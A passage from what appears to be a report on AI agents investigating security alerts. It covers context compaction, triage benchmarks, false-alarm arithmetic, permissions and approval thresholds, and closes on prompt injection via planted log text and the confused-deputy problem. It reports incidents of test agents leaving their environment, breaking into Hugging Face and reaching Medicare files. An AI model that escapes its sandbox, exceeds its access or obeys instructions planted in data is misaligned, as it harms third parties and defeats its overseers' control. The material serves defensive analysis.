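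The paper's main theorem is that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message Alice could send Bob. This holds because the two problems have the same structure, with the summariser as Alice and the model that later reads the summary as Bob. Computer scientists have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question, so the theorem gives a minimum length for summaries that answer those questions, however good the model that writes them.

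Suppose an agent has seen 10,000 session numbers, each 64 bits long, and may later have to say whether any particular session was among them. To get every answer right, the summary has to identify the whole set. A set of N items chosen from U possibilities takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits, which here is

10,000 × (64 − 13.3) ≈ 507,000 bits

The full list takes 640,000 bits, so a perfect summary can be at most about a fifth shorter. At compaction, the bookkeeper's session number is one of thousands, and the agent may have no reason to keep it.

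A summary can be much shorter if some errors are acceptable. A Bloom filter is a compact table that matches every item on a list but occasionally also matches one that isn't on it. With a 1% chance of a false match, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per session, or 96,000 bits in total.

This works well for a single lookup but badly for a long list. If the agent checks 1,000 harmless sessions against the filter, it is almost certain to get at least one false match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is over 99.9%). To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the filter would need about 24 bits per session. Tirmazi and colleagues make the same argument about an agent that has to check a program's software packages against a list of packages with known security flaws.

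Another theorem in the paper compares compacting a history by keeping some of the original items with compacting it by writing something new. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to name, and the agent must remember exactly which ones it has seen. Keeping the names takes up to 10,240 bits. Using one bit per possible item to mark whether the agent has seen it stores the same information in 1,024 bits. A well-written summary can therefore preserve more than a selection of the same length.

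However, language models' summaries may not come close to the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context containing a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a particular item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size made far fewer errors, and a control experiment showed that compaction had lost the information.

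This was a hard test, since an ordinary summary isn't meant to preserve thousands of separate items. A sensible agent would save such a list to a file and search it. But investigations produce long lists of addresses, accounts and session numbers, and an agent that relies on its summary to keep track of them is likely to lose some.

The theory covers a single compaction. In a long session, each new summary builds on the previous one, so it can lose more of the original history but cannot restore any. OpenAI's Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. However, the limits apply only when an agent answers from the summary without going back to the logs.

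Wang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that compaction may not be the main cause of omissions in shorter investigations. They set Codex to compact at 80,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and at 900,000 for MiniMax-M3. Both models cited sufficient evidence for 68.4% of the 38 actions for which every model had retrieved it. But these are different models, and the scores don't show whether compaction caused any particular omission.

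### Whether a larger window would solve the problem

A larger context window delays compaction, but a model still tends to perform worse as its context gets longer. Tirmazi and colleagues call this "context rot" and write that a model's effective context window, the length up to which it still works well, is often much shorter than the advertised one.

The size of this effect in the best current models is uncertain. Anchan and Sen found a steep decline, but in a small model and with far shorter contexts. Cadet and colleagues saw little or no decline when they doubled the number of summaries, but their models are older. Neither experiment shows how reliably a model like Astra would read a window containing 900,000 tokens of logs. A firm that plans to depend on an agent reading long logs should test it with its own records, for example by placing a few known attack records at different points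 in a long log and checking whether the agent uses them.

A million-token context window would hold only about a thirtieth of an average APTInvestBench scenario. Unless windows become many times larger, the agent will still have to search, and most of the evidence in Wang and colleagues' tests went missing because the agents did not find it.

### What the losses mean for integration

An investigator in a staged pipeline can also lose evidence when searching the logs, deciding which records belong together and writing a report, so these losses should not all be attributed to replacing the pipeline with one agent. Wang and colleagues did not test human analysts or a staged pipeline on the same cases. Astra's 48% of provable actions found would be a large improvement if analysts would find 30% in the time available, but a serious step backwards if they would find 90%.

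The results support the weak claim that gaps remain inside an integrated agent. Astra had complete logs and no colleague to hand the case to, but its reports still lacked sufficient evidence for about half of the provable actions.

These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the total loss of evidence stays the same. When Cadet and colleagues raised the prompt limit, recall on one incident rose by 71 percentage points, and no equal loss appeared elsewhere. Better models also reduced the total loss, although their reports left out some of the additional evidence they found. Neither result refutes the strong claim that integration only moves losses, because neither study compared an agent with a pipeline or a team. But if engineers can remove a loss by changing one setting, there is no general reason to expect an equal loss somewhere else.

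## Which alerts and leads the agent pursues

Each APTInvestBench investigation began with three leads that the researchers had chosen. In a working SOC, someone first has to decide which alerts to investigate. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the average share left uninvestigated at about 28%. Prophet, which sells AI agents to SOCs and so has an interest in the problem, surveyed 250 security professionals, and 60% of them said an uninvestigated alert had later turned out to be a serious incident, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026).

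Human teams cope by investigating the alerts that look most severe and ignoring many of the others, as the night analyst at the engineering firm did when she left the sign-in alert for the morning. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News in January 2026, Prophet promises that its agent will fully investigate every alert as soon as it arrives, whatever its severity, and that people will only review the verdicts.

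If this works, it closes a real gap. *Alert fatigue is costing you*, from Intezer, another seller, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer estimates that for an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year, this means about 50 real threats that nobody would have looked at. Agents already work at this scale. Google Cloud says its triage agent has investigated over 5 million alerts, a claim that TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* dates to June 2026, though the agent's 60-second verdicts can still be wrong.

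### What it costs to look at everything

Suppose a large company gets 10,000 alerts a day and its agent reads 60,000 tokens for each. At $4 per million tokens, that would cost $2,400 a day, or 24 cents an alert. The token count and the price are assumptions, and the model's output and the log searches would cost extra. Even so, people would cost far more. A thorough human investigation takes 75 minutes on average, according to Prophet's survey, so 10,000 of them would take 12,500 hours a day, or about 1,560 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

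But 60,000 tokens are too few for a thorough investigation. An agent normally sends its whole context to the model again at every step, so 60,000 tokens might cover ten steps with an average context of 6,000 tokens. An investigation that used fifty times as many tokens would cost $12 an alert, or $120,000 a day for 10,000 alerts.

A company can therefore afford a brief look at every alert, but not a deep investigation of each one. For the same $2,400, it could spend 20,000 tokens on each of 9,000 alerts and 420,000 on each of the other 1,000. Something then has to pick the 1,000, probably from a quick first look, which is also how a Tier 1 analyst decides what to escalate.

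The timing of an investigation matters as well as its depth. An agent that closed the bookkeeper's sign-in alert on arrival would have missed the copying, which began later. Checking every alert again after an hour would cost another $2,400, which many companies would consider cheap.

### Investigating an alert or repeating it

If an agent receives an alert that a cloud access key has been stolen and only repeats it, its verdict is correct but adds nothing. Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services call this "alert parroting" in *SIR-Bench* (2026), and they built a benchmark to distinguish it from real investigation.

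They took 129 patterns from past incidents and replayed them, with variations, in test cloud accounts. Of the 794 resulting cases, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless events that looked like attacks. Security engineers listed what a good investigation of each case should find. A finding counts as novel if it was not in the alert, is evidence in its own right, and required the agent to use a tool. For the stolen key, novel findings might include the accounts the thief entered and the files he took.

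Amazon's agent identified 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, leaving 85 false alarms. Begimher and colleagues write that Tier 2 analysts typically identify 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The analyst figures come from SOC records rather than the same cases, so the comparison is rough.

The agent found far less of the detail. Begimher and colleagues report that it made 41.9% of the expected novel findings overall, but the four types of attack scored 41.9%, 35.7%, 25.2% and 18.0%, so the overall figure should be lower. Weighting each type by its number of attacks gives about 34%. The agent scored lowest on malicious programs. It could read only the cloud provider's log of account activity, which does not show what programs do inside a machine.

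An agent can thus be right about nearly every attack and still miss most of what the attacker did. This may be good enough for sorting alerts, but a responder who has to remove the intruder needs the missing details.

### The queue after the agent

False alarms are a bigger problem for the promise because real attacks are rare. Suppose that one of the day's 10,000 alerts is a real attack and the agent performs as it did on SIR-Bench. It has a 97.1% chance of passing the attack along, but it also passes along 26.6% of the other 9,999 alerts, or about 2,660 false alarms.

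| Real attacks among 10,000 alerts | Real attacks passed on, on average | False alarms passed on | Share of passed-on alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2,660 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 2,657 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 97 | 2,633 | 3.6% |

The last row may be closer to what some companies see. If Intezer's 50 overlooked threats are 1% of all confirmed incidents, its typical customer has about 5,000 incidents a year, or just over 1% of its alerts. Most of those incidents are presumably much less serious than the theft of a firm's designs.

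Someone has to review the alerts the agent passes on. At five minutes each, 2,660 alerts would take 222 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for 28 analysts. A team of ten could review 960 per shift, so the agent would have to dismiss at least 90% of false alarms for them to keep up. Otherwise the team must sample again, this time from the agent's verdicts. The queue is much shorter than before, but the gap has moved to whoever reviews the agent. A company could avoid the review by letting the agent act on its own verdicts, but the agent might then lock 2,660 harmless accounts to stop one intruder.

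This arithmetic is only an illustration, because SIR-Bench's cases are not raw alerts. Its harmless cases were designed to look suspicious, while many real alerts are easy to dismiss, so an agent might do considerably better on a normal day's alerts. It could also do worse on kinds of alert that the benchmark doesn't include. The benchmark's breakdown by attack type implies about 100 false alarms rather than 85, which would raise the 2,660 to about 3,130.

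The vendor Prophet says its agent is consistently more than 98% accurate, but at 10,000 alerts a day, a 2% error rate would still produce 200 wrong verdicts. Tired reviewers may also stop checking the agent's verdicts. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a summary of an industry survey, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The greatest risk it identifies is an analyst who trusts the tool too much.

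### Why equal scores can hide very different workloads

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the model, and a benchmark's main score may not reveal it. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models on 51 simulated days at a company where one employee was careless, one was disgruntled and one was stealing data. The main scores cover only the disgruntled employee and the thief. Each model first read the records in seven-day windows and escalated anyone who showed at least two suspicious signs. It then received each escalated person's full timeline and gave a verdict.

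Eight of the ten models scored 0.80 out of 1 for their verdicts. They accused both offenders but also an innocent man, whose account the thief had entered after tricking him by phone. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised him as a victim.

Flynt also ran the models on records from before the offenders had done anything wrong, so every flag was a false alarm. Of the eight models with equal verdict scores, six flagged 2.3% of employees or fewer, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 6.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 81.3% (39 of 48 people). Llama 3.3 still matched the others' verdict score because the verdict stage cleared nearly everyone the model had escalated. In the main test, Llama 3.3 sent 41 people to that stage, while DeepSeek v3.2 sent three.

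Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024, and a company choosing a model today would probably not pick it. However, a score based only on final verdicts leaves out the work needed to reach them, and this is true for newer models too.

### What makes a model suspicious

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) looked more closely at false alarms. The researchers split logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios into chunks and asked five models about one chunk at a time, so the models could not choose their own searches. All five models came out in 2025, so newer ones may raise fewer false alarms.

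Every model flagged all five attacks in the part of the triage test that used data from a DARPA exercise. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 24, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, they treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as strong evidence of a cover-up. In 17, they cited the order of events, and sometimes a burst of activity.

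Most of the false alarms, 350 across all four kinds of task, came from only one or two models. Anand and colleagues suggest that a company could reduce the number by using several models together. Asking three models about every alert would triple the $2,400 cost and might be worth it, but the benefit would depend on how their answers were combined. In the tests on the researchers' own data, GPT-5 mini caught only two of five attacks, so a group that included it and required unanimous agreement would have missed at least three.

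Smaller models did about as well as larger ones on many tasks, which supports using a smaller model for the initial review. When the researchers lowered the threshold for suspicion to include events that a model had rated "medium", most models raised more false alarms and often caught no additional attacks.

### How far to follow a lead

After picking an alert, an agent must decide where to search and when to stop. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. The agent starts from one alert and writes its own database queries across up to 57 tables of logs. It gets full marks for the right answer and partial marks for reaching an intermediate step.

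Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with an average of 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Both models date from November 2025, and several newer generations have followed. Wu and colleagues ran most of their search strategy experiments on even older models, so the patterns in their results are more useful than the scores.

Allowing more steps helped a lot at first, with most of the gain coming by step 15 for the models tested. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, rose from about 0.07 with five steps to 0.37 with 25. Starting again worked better than continuing. Allowing GPT-4o up to three attempts raised its score from 0.354 to 0.563 for about twice the cost. However, the test software told the agent when an answer was wrong and it should try again. Nobody can do this in a real investigation, so a company would have to pay for repeat attempts on cases the agent had already got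 right, and would still have to choose between conflicting answers.

Weaker models also tended to submit an answer too readily. A larger token budget doesn't help an agent that stops early, and even GPT-6 Astra left most of its budget unused in APTInvestBench.

The agents relied on alerts from other tools to direct their search. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with raw logs only, and 0.459 with alerts only. The alerts-only score overstates the alerts' value, because Wu and colleagues wrote the questions from them. The drop from 0.260 to 0.213 when alerts were removed is more informative, because working from raw logs alone resembles investigating an attack that no detector has recognised.

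An agent that investigates every alert will still miss an attack that doesn't trigger one. The slow transfer from the engineering firm, for example, would never have entered the agent's queue. Because investigations are cheap, the firm could lower its detectors' thresholds to catch more. If doing this raised the large company's 10,000 alerts to 50,000, the agent would cost $12,000 a day, which is still affordable, but at SIR-Bench's rates it would pass along 13,300 false alarms a day.

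### Why decoys and slow attacks work

An attacker can exploit any rule for choosing which alerts get attention. Suppose the agent ranks the day's alerts and investigates the top 1,000 in depth. If the real attack ranks 900th, the agent will investigate it. If the attacker also causes 200 harmless events that look more alarming, the attack drops to 1,100th and gets only a brief look. The attacker doesn't have to hide anything or deceive the agent about any single event. Decoys take little effort to create, but every investigation they cause uses the defender's resources.

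Slow activity exploits the rule in the opposite way, by never looking urgent. An agent that needs two suspicious signs within seven days will not escalate an attack that produces one every ten days, however long it continues. Flynt describes a thief who copies files, compresses them and later moves the archive to a cloud folder, and shows that each step alone can stay below the threshold. All ten models reconstructed this theft, but only after the thief's other behaviour had brought him to the verdict stage, where they received his whole timeline.

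A longer window or a lower threshold would catch more slow attacks but also flag more innocent people, and no single setting suits every threat. The careless employee in Flynt's simulation put a password or access key in shared code. This was one serious event with no second sign, so the two-sign rule would never have flagged him. Flynt's system needs a separate scan for such cases.

The LEGION agents handled extra misleading events well but did much worse against slow campaigns. The misleading events were background noise, not decoys aimed at the agents' priorities.

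### Randomising, auditing and retuning the rules

A defender can make attention less predictable by investigating some low-priority alerts at random. If each has a 5% chance of a deep investigation, the chance that at least one of an attack's k alerts gets one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Low-priority alerts the attack causes | Chance of at least one deep investigation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
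| 60 | 95% |

In the large company, randomly checking 5% of the 9,000 daily low-priority alerts would mean checking 450 a day, which would add $756 to the daily bill at 420,000 tokens each. Random checks work best against long attacks, which cause more alerts, and are hard to defeat with decoys because an alert's rank doesn't affect its chance of being checked. If an attacker added 1,000 low-priority decoys and the company still checked 450 alerts, each alert's chance would only fall from 5% to 4.5%. But a one-night theft may cause just one or two alerts, and an agent that checks the right alert can still misjudge it.

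Random checks also let the company estimate how many attacks its rules miss. If n random checks find no attacks, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After one day's 450 clean checks, there could still be up to 60 attacks among the 9,000 alerts. After 30 days and 13,500 clean checks, the limit would be about two a day. A human team that ignores its low-priority alerts cannot make this estimate. The estimate is valid only if deep investigations detect every attack they examine, so the company should occasionally have a person repeat an investigation.

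Written records make the rules easier to audit. Google Cloud says its triage agent logs its evidence, reasoning and decisions. If the engineering firm had used an agent with such a log, it could have found out the next day why the sign-in alert had waited, and searched for other cases closed for the same reason. The list of searches a model ran is more reliable than its written reasoning, which may not be the real cause of its decision.

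Retuning has the best evidence behind it. Anand and colleagues rewrote the models' instructions after looking at their mistakes, adding examples of real attacker behaviour and naming common harmless causes. GPT-5 mini's combined score for spotting stolen data rose from 0.12 to 0.62, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. The same kind of change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's triage score from 0.22 to 0.13, so a company has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

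Prophet expects engineers to use feedback from investigating every alert to find detection rules that produce mostly noise, then adjust or retire them. This is sensible but risks missing rare attacks. If employees at the engineering firm travel often, months of feedback will show that sign-ins from abroad are nearly always harmless, and the firm may tell its agent to ignore them. The bookkeeper's intruder would then get less attention than before. Before adopting a new rule, the firm could replay old attacks, including slow ones, to check that the agent would still pursue them.

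## What the agent can see and is allowed to do

An agent may pick the right alert, search well and reach the right conclusion, and still fail to stop a theft. At the engineering firm, it might find no trace of the transfer because the firm never kept the network logs. It might see the transfer but lack permission to cut the connection. Or it might need evidence from the file-sharing site's own servers, which the firm has no right to search. Better reasoning does not solve these problems, so a single agent has them as much as a pipeline does.

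### Records that nobody kept

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives a simple example of missing telemetry. The guidance, from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, covers log platforms (SIEM, for security information and event management) and automated-response platforms (SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response). In the example, an organisation has 12 servers for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins, but only 10 send logs to the SIEM. The security team cannot see what happens on the other two.

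If sign-ins were spread evenly and at random over the 12 servers, one in six would go to the two that send no sign-in records to the SIEM. An intruder who signed in three times would have about a 0.5% chance of never appearing there. But those two servers might handle every sign-in at one office, and an intruder there could sign in a hundred times without appearing in the SIEM.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a failed query often returns no report, which staff can take to mean that there was nothing to report. An agent can likewise take an empty search result to mean that nothing happened, even when logs are missing. The firm could reduce this risk by attaching a coverage note to each result, such as "no matches, but two of 12 servers sent no logs".

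Records also expire. The Directorate suggests, as a starting point, keeping administrative and security events for at least a year and informational logs, which give context for other events, for 90 days. Those periods would have covered the eight-week intrusion at Ireland's health service. But if the engineering firm discovered its theft after four months, it would still have the record of the bookkeeper's sign-in, which would prove that someone had got in, but probably not the network records needed to prove that the files had left.

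The agent may see only a trimmed copy of the logs, even before they expire. Most SIEM vendors charge by the quantity of logs, so the Directorate recommends extracting the fields that matter for security and leaving out the rest. Whoever chooses those fields could drop the session number to save money, which would repeat the fault in the firm's alert format. The Directorate also recommends storing the original logs in a separate repository first. The agent could then recover the number if it has access to the repository as well as the SIEM.

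Collecting every log is rarely practical because heavy logging slows down devices, adds network traffic and tends to produce more false alarms. The Directorate accepts that an organisation may collect logs from only some of its desktop computers. Such choices limit what even a perfect investigator can establish. In APTInvestBench, the available logs did not contain enough evidence to prove 18% of attack actions.

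### The trade-off in every permission

In other cases the records exist, but the agent is not allowed to read them or act on them. The usual reason is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions they need to do their job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this principle among its rules for designing secure systems. Restricting permissions limits the damage from an accident, an error or an attack. For example, a program that can only read logs cannot lock the payroll account by mistake.

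For an integrated agent, the principle creates a trade-off, because each permission that closes a gap also increases the harm that a mistaken or compromised agent can do. At the engineering firm, the choices might look like this:

| Permission | Gap it closes | Harm if the agent is wrong or compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Read all logs | The agent can connect the sign-in, the download and the transfer | It can expose the activity of every employee |
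| Block one connection for 30 minutes | It can interrupt the transfer | One legitimate upload arrives late |
| Disable ordinary accounts | It can remove an intruder at night | Employees cannot work |
| Disable any account | It need not wait for the finance director | Payroll stops, and the agent could lock out the people who would correct it |

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program with a fixed job. A payroll program reads the same tables every month, so an engineer can list them. An investigator doesn't know which records it will need until it has read some of the others. If the firm gives the agent access to only a few logs, it brings back the weakness of the staged pipeline, in which somebody has to predict which details will matter.

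The firm can ease this problem by granting permission to read separately from permission to act. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction between permission to read and permission to write. An agent with broad access to logs but little power to change anything can still follow a lead anywhere, which is the main advantage of integration, and it cannot directly stop the payroll. However, it remains a serious privacy risk and has to ask someone else to contain an attack.

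Saltzer and Schroeder also describe a "prescript," a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. The rule gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. The finance director's consent is a prescript, and it serves the same purpose whether an analyst or an agent makes the request.

A tool's position in the network can limit it as much as a missing permission. Organisations sometimes put their log store in a sealed-off part of the network that lets in only log traffic, so that intruders cannot alter the records. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a SOAR platform in the same place may have fewer ways to respond to an attack. An integrated agent would have the same difficulty, since it needs to be near the logs and to reach the machines it may have to isolate.

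### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the most detailed official advice on permissions. The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and the minimum permissions for its task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. They also advise checking an agent's permission at every request, because if the software checks only at start-up, the agent may go on using a permission that no longer applies.

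A person should have to approve high-impact actions, and the designers or operators should decide which actions count as high-impact. Otherwise, an agent could avoid seeking the finance director's approval for a lockout by classifying it as routine.

The agencies also recommend separate agents for different functions, for example one that only reads and another that only carries out actions, with strict controls on what passes between them. This agrees with the designers who keep some handoffs on purpose. The agencies support their advice with hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements, so it reflects expert judgement about risk and does not show how many attacks a divided system would miss.

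The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. That part of the advice is hard to reconcile with an integrated defender, because an agent that reads every log and can lock finance accounts clearly exceeds those limits.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) is more permissive and allows autonomous actions that are narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. It also suggests that AI could run several prepared responses in parallel during a surge of incidents, with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. But it calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Disabling an account falls under both rules, because it changes the state of a system but a firm can approve it in advance and undo it in seconds.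 The firm has to decide which rule applies.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). Formal guidance will eventually replace the advice.

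According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC also warns that compaction could remove important constraints from an agent's context. It suggests repeating critical instructions, but tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. The engineering firm should therefore put its rule about finance accounts in the software that disables accounts, because a poor summary could delete the rule if it exists only in the agent's instructions.

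### When approval becomes the slowest step

Permission matters more as investigation gets faster. SC Media reports that Google's security agents can reduce a half-hour manual investigation to a minute. If the company's claim is right and a person then takes 20 minutes to approve the response, approval takes up 20 of the 21 minutes.

The total time falls from 50 minutes to 21. Investigation becomes 30 times as fast, but the whole process becomes only 2.4 times as fast, and approval's share of the total time rises from 40% to 95%. An agent that investigated instantly would save only one more minute.

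The table adds two cases in which the firm approved the response in advance. It assumes the transfer is already running at 4 gigabytes an hour when the alert arrives.

| Investigator | Approval | Total time | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 3.3 GB |
| Person | In advance | 30 minutes | 2.0 GB |
| Agent | 20 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.4 GB |
| Agent | In advance | 1 minute | 0.07 GB |

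The agent saves 29 minutes and advance approval saves another 20, which the firm could get without buying an agent. If a test gave advance approval only to the agent, all 49 minutes would wrongly appear to come from the agent's design.

Twenty minutes may be optimistic. The finance director took 90 minutes, which would bring the agent's total to 91 minutes, almost all of it waiting. Appointing a deputy who is on call at night might save the firm more time than a better model.

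CrowdStrike found that intruders took 29 minutes on average to move to a second machine, so the 21-minute response would leave eight minutes to spare if the alert came at the moment of the break-in. The fastest intruder it recorded took 27 seconds, so even the one-minute response would be too late.

### Acting first or asking first

Supporters of automatic containment argue that a defence cannot wait for people when attacks take minutes, and that some disruption is acceptable in exchange for speed. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) told organisations to assume that breaches will happen and to focus on fast containment and recovery, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian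 Signals Directorate asks boards to accept more frequent brief outages of websites and other internet-facing services, including outages from a faulty patch, because attackers can now develop ways to exploit a vulnerability within hours.

Microsoft offers the most concrete evidence that automatic containment can work at scale. It says its rule-based system disrupts attacks such as ransomware in three minutes on average, and contains tens of thousands of attacks a month, with a "99.99% confidence rating". Microsoft does not explain how it calculated that rating or say how many harmless users and devices the system has isolated. If the rating meant one wrong action in every 10,000, a system that acted 50,000 times a month would make five mistakes a month. The system handles well-known attack patterns, so its record is weak evidence of how it would handle ambiguous cases like the bookkeeper's.

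The case for requiring approval is that a mistake can do harm and the agent may lack relevant information. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the user or system, and disrupt services. It considers these platforms unsuitable for most organisations that lack an experienced security team or a well-established SIEM. A person may also know something that isn't in the logs, such as that the bookkeeper is finishing the payroll from a hotel abroad.

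The Directorate does not estimate how often wrong containment happens or what it costs. This is a serious weakness in the evidence on both sides, because the right policy depends on those numbers. The dependence is simple to write down. Let p be the chance that the event is an attack, L the extra loss from waiting for approval if it is one, and W the cost of a wrong lockout. If the approver always decides correctly, the firm should act without asking when

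p × L > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as p > W / (W + L).

Suppose waiting during an attack would cost $50,000 in stolen designs. In an ordinary week, a wrong lockout costs $2,000 in lost work, so the agent should act alone whenever the chance of an attack is above about 4%. In payroll week, a wrong lockout costs $40,000, and the threshold rises to 44%. In the earlier example, a session with all three warning signs had a 73% chance of being an attack, so the agent should act alone in either week. But the chance was only about 2% when some employees uploaded projects from abroad, so the agent should then ask first in either week.

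If a deputy replies within a couple of minutes and waiting costs only $5,000, the thresholds rise to 29% in an ordinary week and 89% in payroll week. At 73%, the agent should still act alone in an ordinary week but ask in payroll week. A firm that can reach a decision maker quickly therefore has less reason to give its agent more power.

Real approvers also make mistakes, which weakens the case for asking them. If a tired manager approves every request, the approval step delays the response without providing a useful check. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI in defence.

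The agent has options between locking the account and doing nothing. DIGIT reports that the NCSC distinguishes between people who approve an action beforehand and people who watch and can intervene. At the engineering firm, the agent could block the session's connection to the file-sharing site for 30 minutes without approval while it asks the deputy about the account. A mistaken block would delay one upload. The intruder could switch to another site, so the block would only slow them down, but the deputy may need just 20 minutes.

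This approach fits the Directorate's test of narrow, preapproved and reversible actions, as long as firms also apply the test to each action's consequences. An administrator can unlock an account in seconds, but the lockout may already have caused a missed payday. A hospital can reconnect a computer within a minute and still have delayed a patient's treatment.

### Systems that belong to someone else

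Some gaps lie between organisations. The engineering firm can see files being sent to the file-sharing site, but it can't delete the copies there or search the site's records to find out who downloaded them. The firm can't change this by giving its own agent more permissions.

Two incidents from 2026 show how long information can take to cross such a boundary. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share models and data (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

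Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but OpenAI ran the agents. A defender that could see everything on Hugging Face's network would still have needed OpenAI's help to learn what the intruders were. The boundary between the two companies explains only part of the delay, though, because OpenAI could in principle have noticed on its own that its agents had left the test.

The other delay was much longer. An OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public files on a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates do not show how much of that time passed before OpenAI discovered the access and how much passed between discovery and notice. This matters because slow discovery calls for better monitoring by whoever runs the agent, while slow reporting calls for a duty to notify the victim within a fixed time.

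Organisations can arrange some of this in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that they agree with their AI suppliers on how the suppliers will report vulnerabilities and incidents. A firm could also ask its cloud provider for direct access to the relevant logs and a contact who answers at night. But contracts cover only organisations that already deal with each other. The engineering firm has no agreement with the file-sharing site, so once the files are there, the firm's agent can only ask the site to remove them and wait for a reply.

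## How the agent itself can be deceived or fail

Intruders write part of the evidence against them. Logs record the user names they type in failed sign-ins, the web addresses they request and the names they give to folders on a file server. The defender's own systems supply the rest, such as the time, the session number and the amount of data.

Most programs can reject text from strangers, but a SOC has to keep and read it because its job is to find hostile records. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that systems log suspicious traffic by design, so an attacker can use a single request to deliver both an attack and a message to whoever investigates it.

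A human analyst who found such a message would probably treat it as further evidence of an attack. A language model might treat the message as true or follow its instructions, a weakness that indirect prompt injection exploits. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists the failure to separate instructions from data among the basic weaknesses of agents. The model receives its owner's instructions and the log records as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

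Attackers can deceive an agent by planting instructions or false data, and the false data is harder to stop. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that against the best defences tested, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while planted data disguised as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

### The confused deputy

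Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

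The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using its permission on the wrong person's behalf. An agent that can disable accounts is a deputy of the same kind. The bookkeeper's intruder cannot lock the finance director out directly, but he could use a file name to get the agent to do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that once a model holds credentials, injected text can cause unauthorised changes as well as wrong answers.

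Hardy used the story to argue for "capabilities", which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. A user without the right to change the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler. An agent is harder to protect this way because any text it reads can influence it, whereas the compiler took a file name from one known field.

### Planted text in security logs

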